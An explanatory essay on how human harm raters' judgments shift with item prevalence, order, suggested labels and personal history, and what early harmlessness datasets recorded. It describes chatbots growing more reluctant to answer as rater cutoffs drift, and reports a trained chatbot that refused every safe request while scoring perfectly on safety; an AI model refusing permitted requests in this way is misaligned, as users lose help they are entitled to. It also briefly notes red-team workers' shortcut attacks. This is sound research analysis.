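Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. Ordinary carry-over from one item to the next may fully explain it. Suppose a rater flags 60% of borderline items that follow a mild item and 40% of those that follow a harmful one. When half of all items are harmful, the rater flags 50% of borderline items. When only 6% are harmful, almost every borderline item follows a mild one, and the share rises to 0.94 × 60 + 0.06 × 40 = 58.8%, even though the rater's habits have not changed. A model of such carry-over, fitted to people's choices while the mix was constant, predicted how far their judgments would shift once the mix changed.

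People may also be correcting a mistake they only imagine they are making. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge colored dots twice, once with feedback on whether each answer was right and once without. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called more of the borderline dots blue without feedback, as in the original experiments, but fewer with it. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed, so the shift was in their readiness to say "blue".

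Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep saying "no", suspect they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and compensate by saying "yes" more readily. They think people with feedback become more cautious about saying "yes" because they notice that most of their errors are now false alarms.

The remaining explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. It holds that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the mildest and the most severe items around it, and partly by its rank among them. *theories of contextual judgement* gives the formula:

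J = wR + (1 − w)F

R = (item's severity − lowest severity) / (highest severity − lowest severity)

F = (item's rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

J is the judgment, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on the range, which experiments put at roughly 0.5. Take an item with a severity of 40 and place it in two different pools:

| | Mixed pool: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | Mostly mild pool: 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 100 |
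|---|---|---|
| Range part (R) | 40 / 100 = 0.4 | 40 / 100 = 0.4 |
| Rank | 3rd of 6 | 5th of 6 |
| Frequency part (F) | 2 / 5 = 0.4 | 4 / 5 = 0.8 |
| Judgment (J), equal weights | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A rater who calls everything above 0.5 harmful would label the item safe in the mixed pool and harmful in the mostly mild one. The item and the ends of the scale are the same in both pools, so the label changes only because the item ranks higher in the mostly mild pool.

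The theory predicts that a borderline item should look milder again if the rare harmful items also become more extreme, which the other explanations don't obviously predict. Suppose the worst item in the mostly mild pool had a severity of 200 instead of 100. The range part for our item would fall to 0.2 and its judgment to 0.5, right on the cutoff. Levari tested this in 2022. According to Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), widening the range of the rarer category reduced or eliminated the shift. People who were only correcting for too few "yes" answers should have had no reason to respond to the wider range.

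*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports another result that is hard to explain by self-correction. Participants rated how similar colors were without sorting them into categories, so they had no "yes" answers to count, yet the similarities still changed when 90% of the colors came from one side. Range-frequency theory and a model in which people keep adjusting their cutoff predicted the shift in color categories equally well. The explanations could all be partly right. Self-correction would explain why feedback has a strong effect, while rank would explain why the range does.

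### Raters of increasingly safe models

Chatbots produce fewer harmful responses as developers improve them, so the pool that raters see may come to resemble the mostly mild one described above. Any conclusion about these raters is an inference from experiments that used dots, faces and research proposals and did not study people rating AI outputs.

Raters would begin to label milder responses harmful, and the developer would underestimate its progress. Between the two pools, the share of items with a severity above 50 falls from three in six to one in six. A rater who follows the formula reports a fall from three in six to two in six, half of the real improvement. If the developer trains on these labels, the chatbot learns to avoid responses like our item of severity 40, which the same rater used to accept. The next pool is then milder again. In a pool of 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 100, the item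 of severity 20 reaches 0.5, up from 0.4 in the previous pool. Over several rounds, a chatbot could become more and more reluctant to answer while its measured rate of harm barely changed.

Some of this may never happen, because developers rarely show raters a random sample of outputs. Anthropic's crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful replies, which keeps the replies in the pool more severe than those from ordinary use. Written guidelines might also keep a cutoff more stable than a student's private sense of what is ethical would.

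The effect is less dependable than the first experiments suggested. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies in which it appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's, and a simple neural network they trained shifted in the opposite direction. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2026), note that some people, especially older adults, don't show it. The largest relevant test of people without feedback is in Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), which collected judgments of skin lesions from 803 users of a medical image labeling app. Without feedback, users were slightly more willing to call a lesion cancerous when cancer was rarer, but the difference was not significant. Cancer was present in 20% of images in one condition and 50% in the other, a milder contrast than 6% against 50%.

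Raters who have to search for harm may err in the other direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-rayed bag. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (Hedges' g of −1.80) and missed more. Small studies found the largest effects, so the true effect may be smaller. Searching a long conversation for one dangerous passage is more like screening baggage than judging a dot. Rare harm might therefore make raters too strict about short, borderline responses and too lax about long transcripts.

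### Example items and suggested labels

Anchoring occurs when a rater's judgment shifts toward a value, label or example seen beforehand. Raters usually see examples in their instructions. An extreme example could make ordinary items look mild by contrast, and a mild example labeled "harmful" could lead raters to lower their cutoff for harm toward that example.

Experimental evidence on the effect of examples is limited. Lyu and colleagues ran control experiments with and without example items and found that the examples did not affect the shift in people's cutoffs. These experiments used simple visual judgments, and they show only that examples neither cause nor prevent the effect of rarity. Examples could still change ratings in other ways. Kern and colleagues gave all their raters a tutorial with sample tweets, so comparing their five designs can't show what effect the samples had. Workers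 in the study by Hettiachchi and colleagues marked many more tweets once they had examples, but their answer options changed at the same time, so either change could be responsible.

Examples that mark the ends of a scale, as in the survey by Li and colleagues, give all raters the same range. By Parducci's formula, this fixes only half of the problem. In the worked example, both pools ran from 0 to 100, but the item's label still changed because its rank changed.

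A developer can also save time by having an AI model suggest a label, which the rater then accepts or corrects. Kern and colleagues expect this to become more common and warn that raters may rely on the suggestion instead of judging for themselves. Their experiment did not include suggested labels, so the warning is a prediction based on earlier research into how people check information that someone else has filled in.

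Testing the prediction would be simple. Researchers would show the same items to two random groups, with a suggested harm score of 30 for one group and 70 for the other. If the groups' average ratings came out at 48 and 58, the suggestions would have moved ratings by 10 points out of a possible 40, a pull of 0.25. Each rating would then behave like this:

rating = 0.75 × rater's own judgment + 0.25 × suggestion

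A pull of that size would make agreement between raters appear to improve, which a developer could mistake for better data. Every rater of an item sees the same suggestion, so differences between raters would shrink by a quarter. If their own judgments had a standard deviation of 20 points, their ratings would have one of 15. The ratings would also include a quarter of any error in the model's suggestions. Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is noisy but low in bias would no longer hold for such labels, because part of each one would come from a model.

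### Random order, calibration items, feedback and pairwise choice

Beck and colleagues recommend showing items in random order until researchers understand order effects better. The order has to differ between raters. In their data, a tweet shown last was last for all 15 of its raters, so averaging the labels did not reduce the 2.8-point disadvantage. If each rater had seen a different order, most tweets would have had an average position within about four places of the middle, which makes a difference of only 0.2 points. With three raters per item, the typical difference would be about 0.5 points. With one rater per item, shuffling would only make the errors random. Shuffling can't help when the whole pool of items becomes milder, because every order contains the same items.

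A developer can detect that kind of change by mixing calibration items, whose severity it already knows, into the ordinary work and checking whether raters still treat them as before. The items have to be borderline, because a rater whose cutoff had moved a long way would still pass a test of obvious cases. In both of the pools above, for example, the items at 0 and 100 score exactly 0 and 1. As in a study of desensitization, the developer would need several matched sets so that no rater sees an item twice.

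The developer could also add enough harmful items to keep the mix constant, but this can take many items. If 60 of 1,000 items are harmful, raising the share to 20% takes 175 extra harmful items, and raising it to half takes 880. Raters would have to read all of them, which could affect their well-being and their sensitivity. Levari's result from 2022 suggests a method that needs fewer items, which is to add a few very severe ones to widen the range. This would need a trial on harm labels first, since a single shocking item can also have a strong contrast effect on the next one.

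Feedback stops the label from spreading to more items but may make raters miss more rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that people were even less willing to report rare targets when they got feedback after every item than when they got none. Feedback at the end of a block had no detectable effect, although all six estimates came from one publication. *When experience does not promote expertise*, on the detection of fake IDs, advises against feedback as a remedy for missed cases. It adds that a human screener would be unnecessary if anyone knew the right answer for each ID.

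The right harm label is itself a matter of judgment. Lyu and colleagues observe that people define "blue" as they see fit unless they get feedback, which imposes the experimenters' definition and makes everyone's answers converge. If a developer corrected Ruth whenever she disagreed with the panel, she would learn to ignore the nerve agent, but she might also learn to ignore what she knows about stalking.

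Feedback might do less damage if it is given in a short session of balanced items before the ordinary work. In Wolfe's data, after a block with feedback in which half of the images showed cancer, people were more willing to report cancer in the next block. This effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and the delay between blocks made no significant difference. Feedback on a block with few cancers had the opposite effect, so the mix of items in a training session matters as much as the feedback.

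Pairwise choice avoids most of these problems. In Parducci's formula, a more severe item always scores higher than a less severe one from the same pool, so a rater who compares the items at 20 and 40 will pick the one at 40 as more harmful in either pool. Fatigue and contrast also cancel if they lower both scores equally, but they may not. If Ruth has just read an item about stalking, she could become more alert to the danger in response B, the friendly reply to a former partner, without changing her view of a curt refusal.

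Pairwise comparisons also don't record how harmful either response is. The Bradley-Terry model converts the same split of votes into the same gap between scores, whether the two severities are 50 and 90 or 5 and 10. As a chatbot becomes safer, more of its pairs will contain two acceptable responses, and the reward model may learn to penalize the slightly less cautious one as heavily as it once penalized a dangerous one. To find out whether a response is acceptable, the developer has to ask raters about it on its own, and their answers again depend on where each rater sets the cutoff.

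## Arguments over whether a different rating is distorted or better informed

Showing items in a different random order to each rater can average out effects like the 8 points that Ruth took off response B because of the nerve agent. It doesn't affect the 20 points she added because a former partner stalked her, and the developer has to decide whether a chatbot should learn from those. Since the 1970s, feminist philosophers and sociologists have argued about the broader question of whether people in a weak social position understand some things better than people in a strong one.

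### What experience can teach

Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) describes the central claim of standpoint theory as the idea that people whom a society marginalizes may know some things better than the people it favors, because of what they experience and how they make sense of it. Her main example is Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, in which a Black housekeeper solves a murder in a rich white family. Blanche's advantages are ordinary ones, such as more evidence and more practice. The family talks freely in front of her because they assume she isn't listening, and she checks what she hears with other people in the Black community, who know a great deal about white households. She has years of practice judging employers' characters because her living depends on it, and she has no stake in the family's good opinion of itself.

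Ruth could have learned in similar ways from being stalked, since it gave her good reason to work out how to tell a clumsy message from one sent to test whether she would answer.

Standpoint theorists usually deny that such knowledge comes automatically. Wylie distinguishes a social location, which everyone has, from a standpoint, which people achieve by working out how their location shapes what they and others can see. Even a standpoint gives people knowledge of only some subjects. Factory workers may know how managers squeeze more work out of them but lack the information to explain why the company moved the factory to their district. Ruth may likewise know a lot about stalkers but nothing about nerve agents.

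Harding (1993) argues in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that marginalized lives supply research questions, but the answers often have to come from elsewhere. On that view, Ruth's rating of 59 is a good reason to find out whether friendly replies restart harassment, but it doesn't prove that they do. Harding also argues that repeating a study with different observers exposes the values they differ on, but not the ones they share. If nobody on the panel that gave response B a 40 has been stalked, comparing its members' ratings has the same weakness.

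### Objections to standpoint theory

The political theorist Susan Hekman objected that standpoint theorists never explain why starting from oppressed people's lives should produce a more objective account. Wylie answers by breaking objectivity into several virtues, such as fit with the evidence, consistency with other knowledge and power to explain. Researchers must then check case by case whether a standpoint improves any of them. This makes the theory easier to defend but less useful to a developer, who wants to know in advance whose rating to prefer.

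Critics also often accuse standpoint theory of relativism, the view that Ruth's rating is right for her and the panel's is right for them. Harding rejects the charge, because standpoint theorists claim some positions are better than others for learning about particular things. A developer can't use relativism anyway, because the chatbot has to give one answer.

Theorists also disagree about whether outsiders can learn what insiders know. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues that people in dominant positions can reach the same standpoint if they work at it, and that the opposite view gives them an excuse for ignorance. If she is right, a developer could teach a panel what survivors of stalking know. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, think that some knowledge of oppression is partly emotional, so detached reasoning can't fully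 replace it. If they are right, a trained panel would always miss some of what survivors know.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which people labeled Twitter images to detect paths to violence among gang-involved young people in Chicago. Even after researchers trained them for the task, social work graduate students gave significantly different labels from people with ties to the community. This difference alone doesn't show which group was right.

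Knowledge can also mislead raters. In another project that Díaz and colleagues cite, medical experts were more likely than other people to mark a text as stating a medical relationship when it didn't, because they already knew the relationship was real. Ruth could make a similar mistake by reading a stalker into a prompt about an ordinary breakup.

### Discounting a rater's word

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. Walter and Mossner quote her as saying that this wrongs people "in their capacity as knowers".

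A developer who deleted Ruth's ratings because "survivors are too emotional" would be judging them by who she is. If the developer instead checked her record, found that she flags every message from a former partner, including plainly harmless ones, and gave those ratings less weight, that decision would be based on her mistakes.

Many developers would use software that drops raters who often disagree with the majority. Such a filter involves no prejudice against survivors, so it isn't clearly wrong on Fricker's account. But if survivors are a small minority of raters and disagree for good reasons, it removes the same information from the training data as a prejudiced developer would.

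### Discernment and threshold

Checking a rater's record means separating two things that both produce extra flags. Raters may be better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, or they may simply flag more readily. Signal detection theory assumes that each item gives the rater an impression of harm, that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for harmless items and one for harmful ones, and that the rater flags anything above a cutoff. Two formulas then describe the rater:

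sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful items that the rater flags, and F is the share of harmless items that the rater flags. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The value of c is negative for a rater who flags readily and positive for one who is reluctant to flag.

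| Rater | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

Raters A and B look very different but are equally good at telling harmful items from harmless ones. Given one of each, either would pick out the harmful item about 86% of the time, while Rater C would do so about 97% of the time. Ruth's history has made her quicker to flag items if she is like A, or better at recognizing which ones are harmful if she is like C.

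A low threshold for flagging items as harmful isn't an error in itself. Suppose that among 50 harmful and 50 harmless items, rater A misses 5 harmful ones and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, while rater B misses 20 and wrongly flags 5. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the two raters are equally useful. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, A's mistakes have a weighted total of 40 and B's have 85. How to weigh the two depends on what the chatbot is for, and if the developer leaves that decision to the raters, each will weigh them differently.

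Applied to Hettiachchi and colleagues' study of misogynistic tweets, with the experts' labels taken as correct, the formulas give a sensitivity of 0.89 and a threshold of 0.47 for left-leaning workers, and a sensitivity of 0.56 and a threshold of 0.13 for right-leaning workers. Right-leaning workers thus flagged tweets more readily and were worse at distinguishing misogynistic tweets from others.

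### Finding an answer key

Both formulas require an answer key showing which items are harmful, and a mistake in that key can reverse the result. Suppose Ruth has the same record as rater A on 100 items, half of which the panel considers harmful. She flags 45 of those 50, plus 20 that the panel considers harmless. Suppose also that 15 of the 20 advise someone to contact a stalker, and later research shows that such advice is dangerous. The corrected key has 65 harmful items, of which she flagged 60, and 35 harmless ones, of which she flagged 5. The correction raises her sensitivity from 1.53 to 2.49 without any change in her ratings. If rater B flagged none of those 15 items, the same correction lowers B's sensitivity from 1.53 to 0.97.

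The speaker's intent is one possible standard for judging whether a rating is correct. It suits threats and insults, although raters can seldom tell what the speaker intended. It works badly for a chatbot's answers, because an answer that nobody meant to be harmful would count as harmless however much it hurt the user.

Another possible standard is the reaction of the people an item is about. Suvarna and colleagues apply this standard by treating in-group labels as correct. It gives weight to those who bear the harm, but it needs a rule for when they disagree. Lilienfeld (2019) cites a survey by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in which 68% of Black respondents but 50% of Latino respondents were offended by "You are a credit to your race". Reactions also depend on the setting. When Suvarna and colleagues placed statements inside invented conversations, some harmless statements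 about Muslims, women and Black people became toxic, while statements about the other groups tended to change in the opposite direction. The standard also doesn't cover the many harmful items that aren't about any group, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Later consequences come closest to what developers care about, but developers rarely learn what a user did next. A single outcome is also weak evidence, because even if harassment resumes in 30% of cases after a friendly reply and only 20% after silence, most people who send the reply will see no further harassment. A study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Such a study is feasible for a common kind of advice but not for every item in a dataset.

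### The dispute over microaggressions

Psychologists have faced the same problem in research on microaggressions, which are subtle, sometimes unintended slights against members of minorities. Researchers usually measure microaggressions by asking people how often they experience them. Lilienfeld (2017) argued that these reports partly measure negative emotionality, a lasting tendency to feel distress and read ambiguous events as hostile.

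In one study he cites, African American students' scores on a microaggression scale had a correlation of 0.21 with a measure of negative emotion, so the two shared about 4% of their variance. He was also suspicious because people who report one kind of slight tend to report the others, even though the slights come from different people in different places. A general tendency to see slights would produce this pattern. Some questionnaires also ask whether an event bothered the person, which mixes the event with the reaction to it.

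Williams (2019), in *Microaggressions*, replied that the concept is well defined and that research links microaggressions both to prejudice in the people who commit them and to the mental health of their targets. One study she used found that students who said they were more likely to make such remarks also scored higher on several measures of prejudice, with average correlations of 0.36 to 0.45. Lilienfeld answered that 16 of the 30 individual correlations were below 0.20. He also pointed out that the researchers had dropped 16 of their 46 remarks because Black respondents did not rate them as even "possibly racist". He took this as a sign that diversity researchers see microaggressions where Black students don't. It is also evidence that these students did not have a very low threshold, since they did not flag every remark.

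Williams and colleagues tested the emotionality argument in three analyses, checking whether reported mistreatment still predicted psychological symptoms after they adjusted for negative emotionality. By Lilienfeld's account, the trait explained a sizable part of the link in two of the three, and microaggressions explained a substantial amount of the symptoms beyond that. Both sides could claim support, because Lilienfeld had always said that the trait explains only part of the link.

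More statistical adjustment may not settle the matter. If years of slights make people more prone to distress, adjusting for that tendency also removes part of the effect of the slights. Lilienfeld raised this objection himself and recommended publishing results both with and without the adjustment. The same advice applies to studies of raters, where harassment might cause anxiety and both the harassment and the anxiety might affect harm ratings.

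In the first of three studies in *Testing Hypersensitive Responses* (West, 2019), 130 people in the United Kingdom reported how often they experienced nine events, such as strangers staring at them or people talking down to them. The questions didn't mention prejudice or ask how the person felt. Ethnic minority participants reported these events more often than White participants did, by about half a standard deviation, but did not report more unrelated misfortunes, such as injuries. People who experienced more of the nine events were less satisfied with their lives, and this link was no stronger for minorities. In a later experiment, 114 people recalled either a slight or a neutral event. Recalling a slight worsened the mood of minority and White participants about equally.

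These results count against the idea that minorities react more strongly to the same slight. They don't show whether people detect slights accurately, which West says the studies were not designed to test. Lilienfeld's argument was also about differences between people within a minority, not between minorities and everyone else. West offers another explanation for why people who report one kind of slight tend to report others. Some people live or work around more prejudice than others, and experiments have found that White people are more negative toward minority members who identify strongly with their group.

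A count of reported slights can't separate these explanations because it doesn't show how many slights were real or how many innocent remarks the person let pass. Someone with rater A's habits would report 45 slights among 100 ambiguous remarks if 10 of the remarks were prejudiced, and someone with rater B's habits would report the same number if 70 were. *Research on Microaggressions and Their Impacts Assesses Neither Microaggressions nor Their Impacts*, a blog post by critics of the field, says that no study its authors know of has compared people's scores on these questionnaires with how the alleged offenders behaved.

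Researchers who study raters are in a better position because they can show everyone the same items. If Ruth still flags more, the reason can't be that she saw different items during the task, and the researchers lack only an answer key. They can also act on a point where the two sides nearly agree. Lilienfeld accepts that people with long experience of racism may respond to features of the context that others overlook, but he worries that they can cite those features afterward to justify any verdict. A researcher could ask Ruth to say beforehand what makes a message from a former partner dangerous, then check whether her ratings of new items follow her rule and whether outcomes support it.

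### Would the rater keep the rating?

A distortion is a shift in a rating that the rater would reject on reflection. One way to test for it without knowing the correct rating is therefore to tell raters what shifted their rating and ask whether they would keep it.

The test works well for item order. Hardly anyone, whatever their politics or history, would defend a shift like Ruth's 8 points for the nerve agent, so a developer can correct for order without asking each rater. The test is less clear for suggested labels, because a rater might reasonably treat an AI model's score as advice.

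Item order is also an easy case because researchers can shuffle the items to see whether order affects the ratings. They can't run a similar experiment to find out whether the stalking affected Ruth's rating. If they ask her an open-ended question about why she chose 59, her answer may be sincere but mistaken, since people often don't know what influenced them.

The test is less reliable when the influence has also changed the person who answers. A rater who has read threats for two years may now pass many that once seemed alarming. If told that long exposure caused the change, this rater might welcome it and say they used to overreact. The calm may be a professional skill or a loss of sensitivity, and the rater's approval is consistent with both. It would help to ask new raters, before their labels have changed, to write down which changes they would want someone to correct. Even so, a beginner's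 judgment isn't automatically right, because beginners can be too easily shocked.

Asking raters about their labels rather than their feelings also helps. A rater may approve of being calm but be dismayed to learn that they now miss four in ten real threats.

Raters can also disown a reaction that was right. Walter and Mossner discuss what the philosopher Alison Jaggar calls "outlaw emotions", such as a woman's unease at a sexist compliment that she believes ought to flatter her. If asked to reflect, she might dismiss the unease and lose the one sign that something was wrong. Pressure makes this more likely. When an employer tells Ruth that her trauma affected a rating, she may think she is being told to change it. A fairer test would also tell other raters what influenced their ratings, including, for some, that they have never dealt with a stalker.

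A rating that fails the test can still be correct. Suppose Ruth rated response B above the cutoff only because the prompt mentioned her former partner's name. She wouldn't defend the name as a reason, but the advice might still be dangerous. The cause of a rating helps show how far to trust the rater on similar items, but it doesn't settle whether this label is true. If the name affects her ratings, she will also flag harmless items that contain it, and a developer can look for those. If trauma taught her how stalkers behave, her ratings should change when the facts in a prompt change, but not when only the name does.

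### A reclaimed slur

A gay man greets his friends online with an anti-gay slur. A gay rater labels the post harmless, and a straight rater labels it harmful.

If the standard is the speaker's intent, the gay rater is right. The straight rater might withdraw the label after learning who the speaker and his friends are, which would mean the disagreement came from missing information rather than different values. A researcher could test how well each rater distinguishes friendly from hostile uses by showing both raters the same slur in posts of each kind. A rater who flags all of the posts, or none of them, can't tell the two uses apart.

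However, reclaimed slurs lowered gay listeners' mood in the Polish experiments that Petrova describes. The gay rater may understand exactly what the post means and still misjudge how it affects others who read it. Both raters could give a useful answer if they were asked separately whether the speaker is attacking someone and whether the post could hurt other readers.

### A weapons question and a veteran with PTSD

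A user asks a chatbot how fighters hid bombs along roads in Iraq. The user could be a historian, a novelist or someone planning an attack. A veteran who served there and has PTSD rates the prompt 80 out of 100 for harm, well above the other raters' scores.

He may see that one detail in the question would be useful only to a person placing a bomb. Or the question may have brought back a memory that felt like danger, as intrusive memories did for veterans with PTSD in the clinical studies. He would probably stand by his rating in either case, so asking him isn't enough. A researcher could instead write four versions of the prompt and have him rate them on different days:

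| | No reminder of his service | Names the town where he served |
|---|---|---|
| General history | 20 | 30 |
| Asks for practical detail | 70 | 80 |

In these invented ratings, the reminder adds 10 points and the practical detail adds 50. The rater calls the prompt harmful because of the detail, and the reminder doesn't change any label at a cutoff of 50. If the reminder added 50 points and the detail 10, the developer should trust his ratings of similar items less, even though the original prompt might still be dangerous.

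None of the three answer keys helps much here, because the same words could come from users with different intentions, the prompt insults no group, and the developer probably won't learn what the user did with the answer. The best substitute may be specialists who know about explosives but have no traumatic memories of them. They could still make the medical experts' mistake of seeing a plan in the question because they know how one would work.

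### A moderator who passes a threat

A moderator with two years' experience approves the message "I know where you park" on a gaming forum. It could be a joke between regulars, the kind the moderator may have learned to recognize. It could also be a real threat that no longer stands out to someone who has read thousands of others.

Actual violence would be a poor standard for checking the moderator's decisions, because people carry out few threats, so nearly all threats would count as harmless. Threats also cause fear, so the researcher could ask recipients whether they felt threatened. The researcher could then use messages labeled this way to compare the moderator's current decisions with those from the first month on a matched set.

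Suppose the moderator at first flagged 90% of threats and 40% of jokes, like rater A, and now flags 60% and 10%, like rater B. The moderator can truthfully claim to have stopped overreacting to jokes, but the people who received the threats can point out that 40% now get through, up from 10%. Sensitivity is 1.53 in both months, so two years of experience have changed the moderator's cutoff but not their ability to tell threats from jokes. If missing a threat does more harm than removing a joke, the moderator's earlier ratings were more useful.

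## Records of harmlessness datasets and experiments that train on them

To tell whether a rating reflects a distortion or the rater's standpoint, a researcher has to know who gave it, what that person had lived through and what else they had just read. The companies that built the first widely used chatbots collected little of this information, and some of it anonymously, so nobody can match it to the ratings.

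### What developers recorded about their raters

Anthropic published two accounts of its early harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues' paper covers the comparisons used to train Anthropic's assistant. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 conversations in which 324 people in the United States tried to make a chatbot say harmful things. OpenAI described its raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The table compares these with a newer research dataset from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

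| Data | Raters | Facts about raters | Standard for harm | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | About 30 regular workers and a larger, changing group | Anonymous survey of 28 regular and 115 other workers | Mostly the worker's own | About 63% with researchers |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | The same 115 survey answers | The worker's own | Kappa of 0.32 on a five-point scale, 0.49 for yes/no |
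| InstructGPT | About 40 | Voluntary anonymous survey | Helpfulness came first in training if the two conflicted | 72.6% between raters |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 | Gender, age, ethnicity, country and politics of each participant | Written definition of toxicity | Alpha of 0.33 to 0.44 within groups |

The Anthropic survey asked about gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability, but not about harassment, trauma or earlier work as a moderator. Ganguli and colleagues estimated how good each worker was at provoking the chatbot, but they could not test whether demographic traits made a difference, because the survey was anonymous. Anonymity made sense because only one of the 28 regular workers was Black and only one had a hearing difficulty, so publishing such traits beside the ratings could have identified people.

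Anthropic also asked the people who reviewed finished conversations how the work made them feel. It received 49 responses from 15 reviewers, and the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. These responses were also anonymous. If the researchers had kept a code for each reviewer, they could have checked whether people who felt upset rated the next conversations differently.

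For Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, Glaese and colleagues wrote the rules on harm in advance and capped how often raters could see examples of certain harms. They raised the number of examples only if raters reported no effect on their well-being. Enforcing such a cap requires a count of the examples raters have seen, which a study of desensitization would also need.

In Anthropic's data, a single worker usually judged each pair of replies, and that worker had also written the prompt. Raters' histories could therefore affect which prompts were written as well as how the replies were labeled. The instructions encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and workers could avoid topics that upset them. Ruth would probably not have written about stalking, so her 20 extra points would be missing from the data even though she had skipped no items.

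The effects of item order are also hard to study here. After each choice, the conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked as more harmful, so the worker's earlier choices tended to make later replies worse. A researcher could look for contrast effects between consecutive turns, but could not separate them from the worker's skill at steering the chatbot.

### What agreement in these datasets means

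Three reviewers each read a sample of 1,000 conversations from Ganguli and colleagues' data and judged how well the attack had worked. Their yes/no verdicts, combined with the attacker's own, had a kappa of 0.49. Across the whole dataset, attackers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. If the verdicts in the sample had the same success rate, two people would have agreed on about 77% of conversations, compared with 55% by chance. Without the attacker's rating, kappa rose to 0.55. Attackers knew what they had been trying to get, which may have affected how they judged the result.

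Some judgments required knowledge that the workers may not have had. Ganguli and colleagues point out that instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine are hard to rate without knowing about weapons or chemistry. Workers could agree that such a reply looks dangerous even if the recipe would not work.

Disagreement can also come from what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed on 69.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. Agreement fell to 61.7% when the researchers asked for one overall preference. Some apparent disagreement about harm may therefore be disagreement about how to weigh harm against helpfulness.

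Higher agreement does not always mean better data. When Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so dropping low scorers would have removed much of the difficult material. Workers' standards could also change during the project. The researchers discussed hard cases with the regular workers in a chat channel and at one stage suggested treating confident factual errors as harmful, so labels from different months may reflect different advice.

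### Disclosure since 2022

The 2022 papers describe how two companies worked at the time. Both have since published methods that replace many human harm ratings with AI ones. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), which reviews how developers choose raters, notes that OpenAI does not disclose many details, and the review bases its account of the company on the InstructGPT paper. Anthropic still trained on preference data in 2026, but the balance between human and AI preferences in current models is unknown. The raters behind a current chatbot may therefore not resemble those in the table.

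Research datasets record more about their raters. DICES links ratings of chatbot conversations to raters' demographics. PLURIHARMS, from 2026, also records raters' experience of online toxicity, and is the only one of these datasets in which a researcher could look for a history like Ruth's. It has 100 raters and 150 prompts, enough to compare people but very little for training a chatbot.

### A US hotline in replies about self-harm

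*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some raters in an OpenAI experiment, when ranking replies about self-harm, favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. The researchers present this as an example of raters falling back on personal biases when instructions leave gaps.

A rater in Ohio who prefers the hotline number has probably pictured a user in Ohio. The rater would probably change the ranking if told that the user lives in Germany, so the preference is a distortion for that user. For an American user, the same preference could be well informed, because someone who has been through a crisis may know that a number on the screen is more useful than advice to look one up.

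Hiring more raters from the same country would not remove the distortion. Suppose 70 of 100 American raters prefer a reply with a US crisis line number to one that advises finding a local crisis line. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the first reply a score 0.85 higher than the second, and the gap would be the same if 700 of 1,000 raters preferred it. The reward model would then favor the US number for everyone whose prompt does not mention a country.

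Mu and colleagues document this rater habit in safety data in a single sentence, which gives neither the number of raters nor the share of rankings affected. They do not report that any trained chatbot gave the US number to people elsewhere, so the habit's effect on chatbots remains an inference.

Anthropic's papers mention other habits among workers. Some workers, who earned a fixed sum per set of conversations, produced attacks quickly by repeatedly asking for an insult that described a particular group and began with a particular letter. Workers who collected helpfulness data often preferred replies with broken web links. Neither paper measures how these habits affected the finished chatbot.

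### The chatbot that refused every safe request

Mu and colleagues traced a chatbot's behavior to a different flaw in human data. Their raters had practiced on similar safety prompts for several months and followed detailed guidelines. For each prompt, a rater generated four replies and scored them from 1 to 7. After the first round of training, the chatbot refused every safe request in the evaluation. It also earned a perfect safety score, since a chatbot that always refuses never says anything harmful.

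The data contained too few refusals of safe requests, though the raters may have scored every reply correctly. It included high-scored refusals of dangerous requests. It also needed low-scored refusals of safe requests, to teach the reward model that refusing is sometimes bad, but only a third of the safe requests came with one. The instructions had asked for a diverse set of replies without specifying how many safe requests needed a refusal among them.

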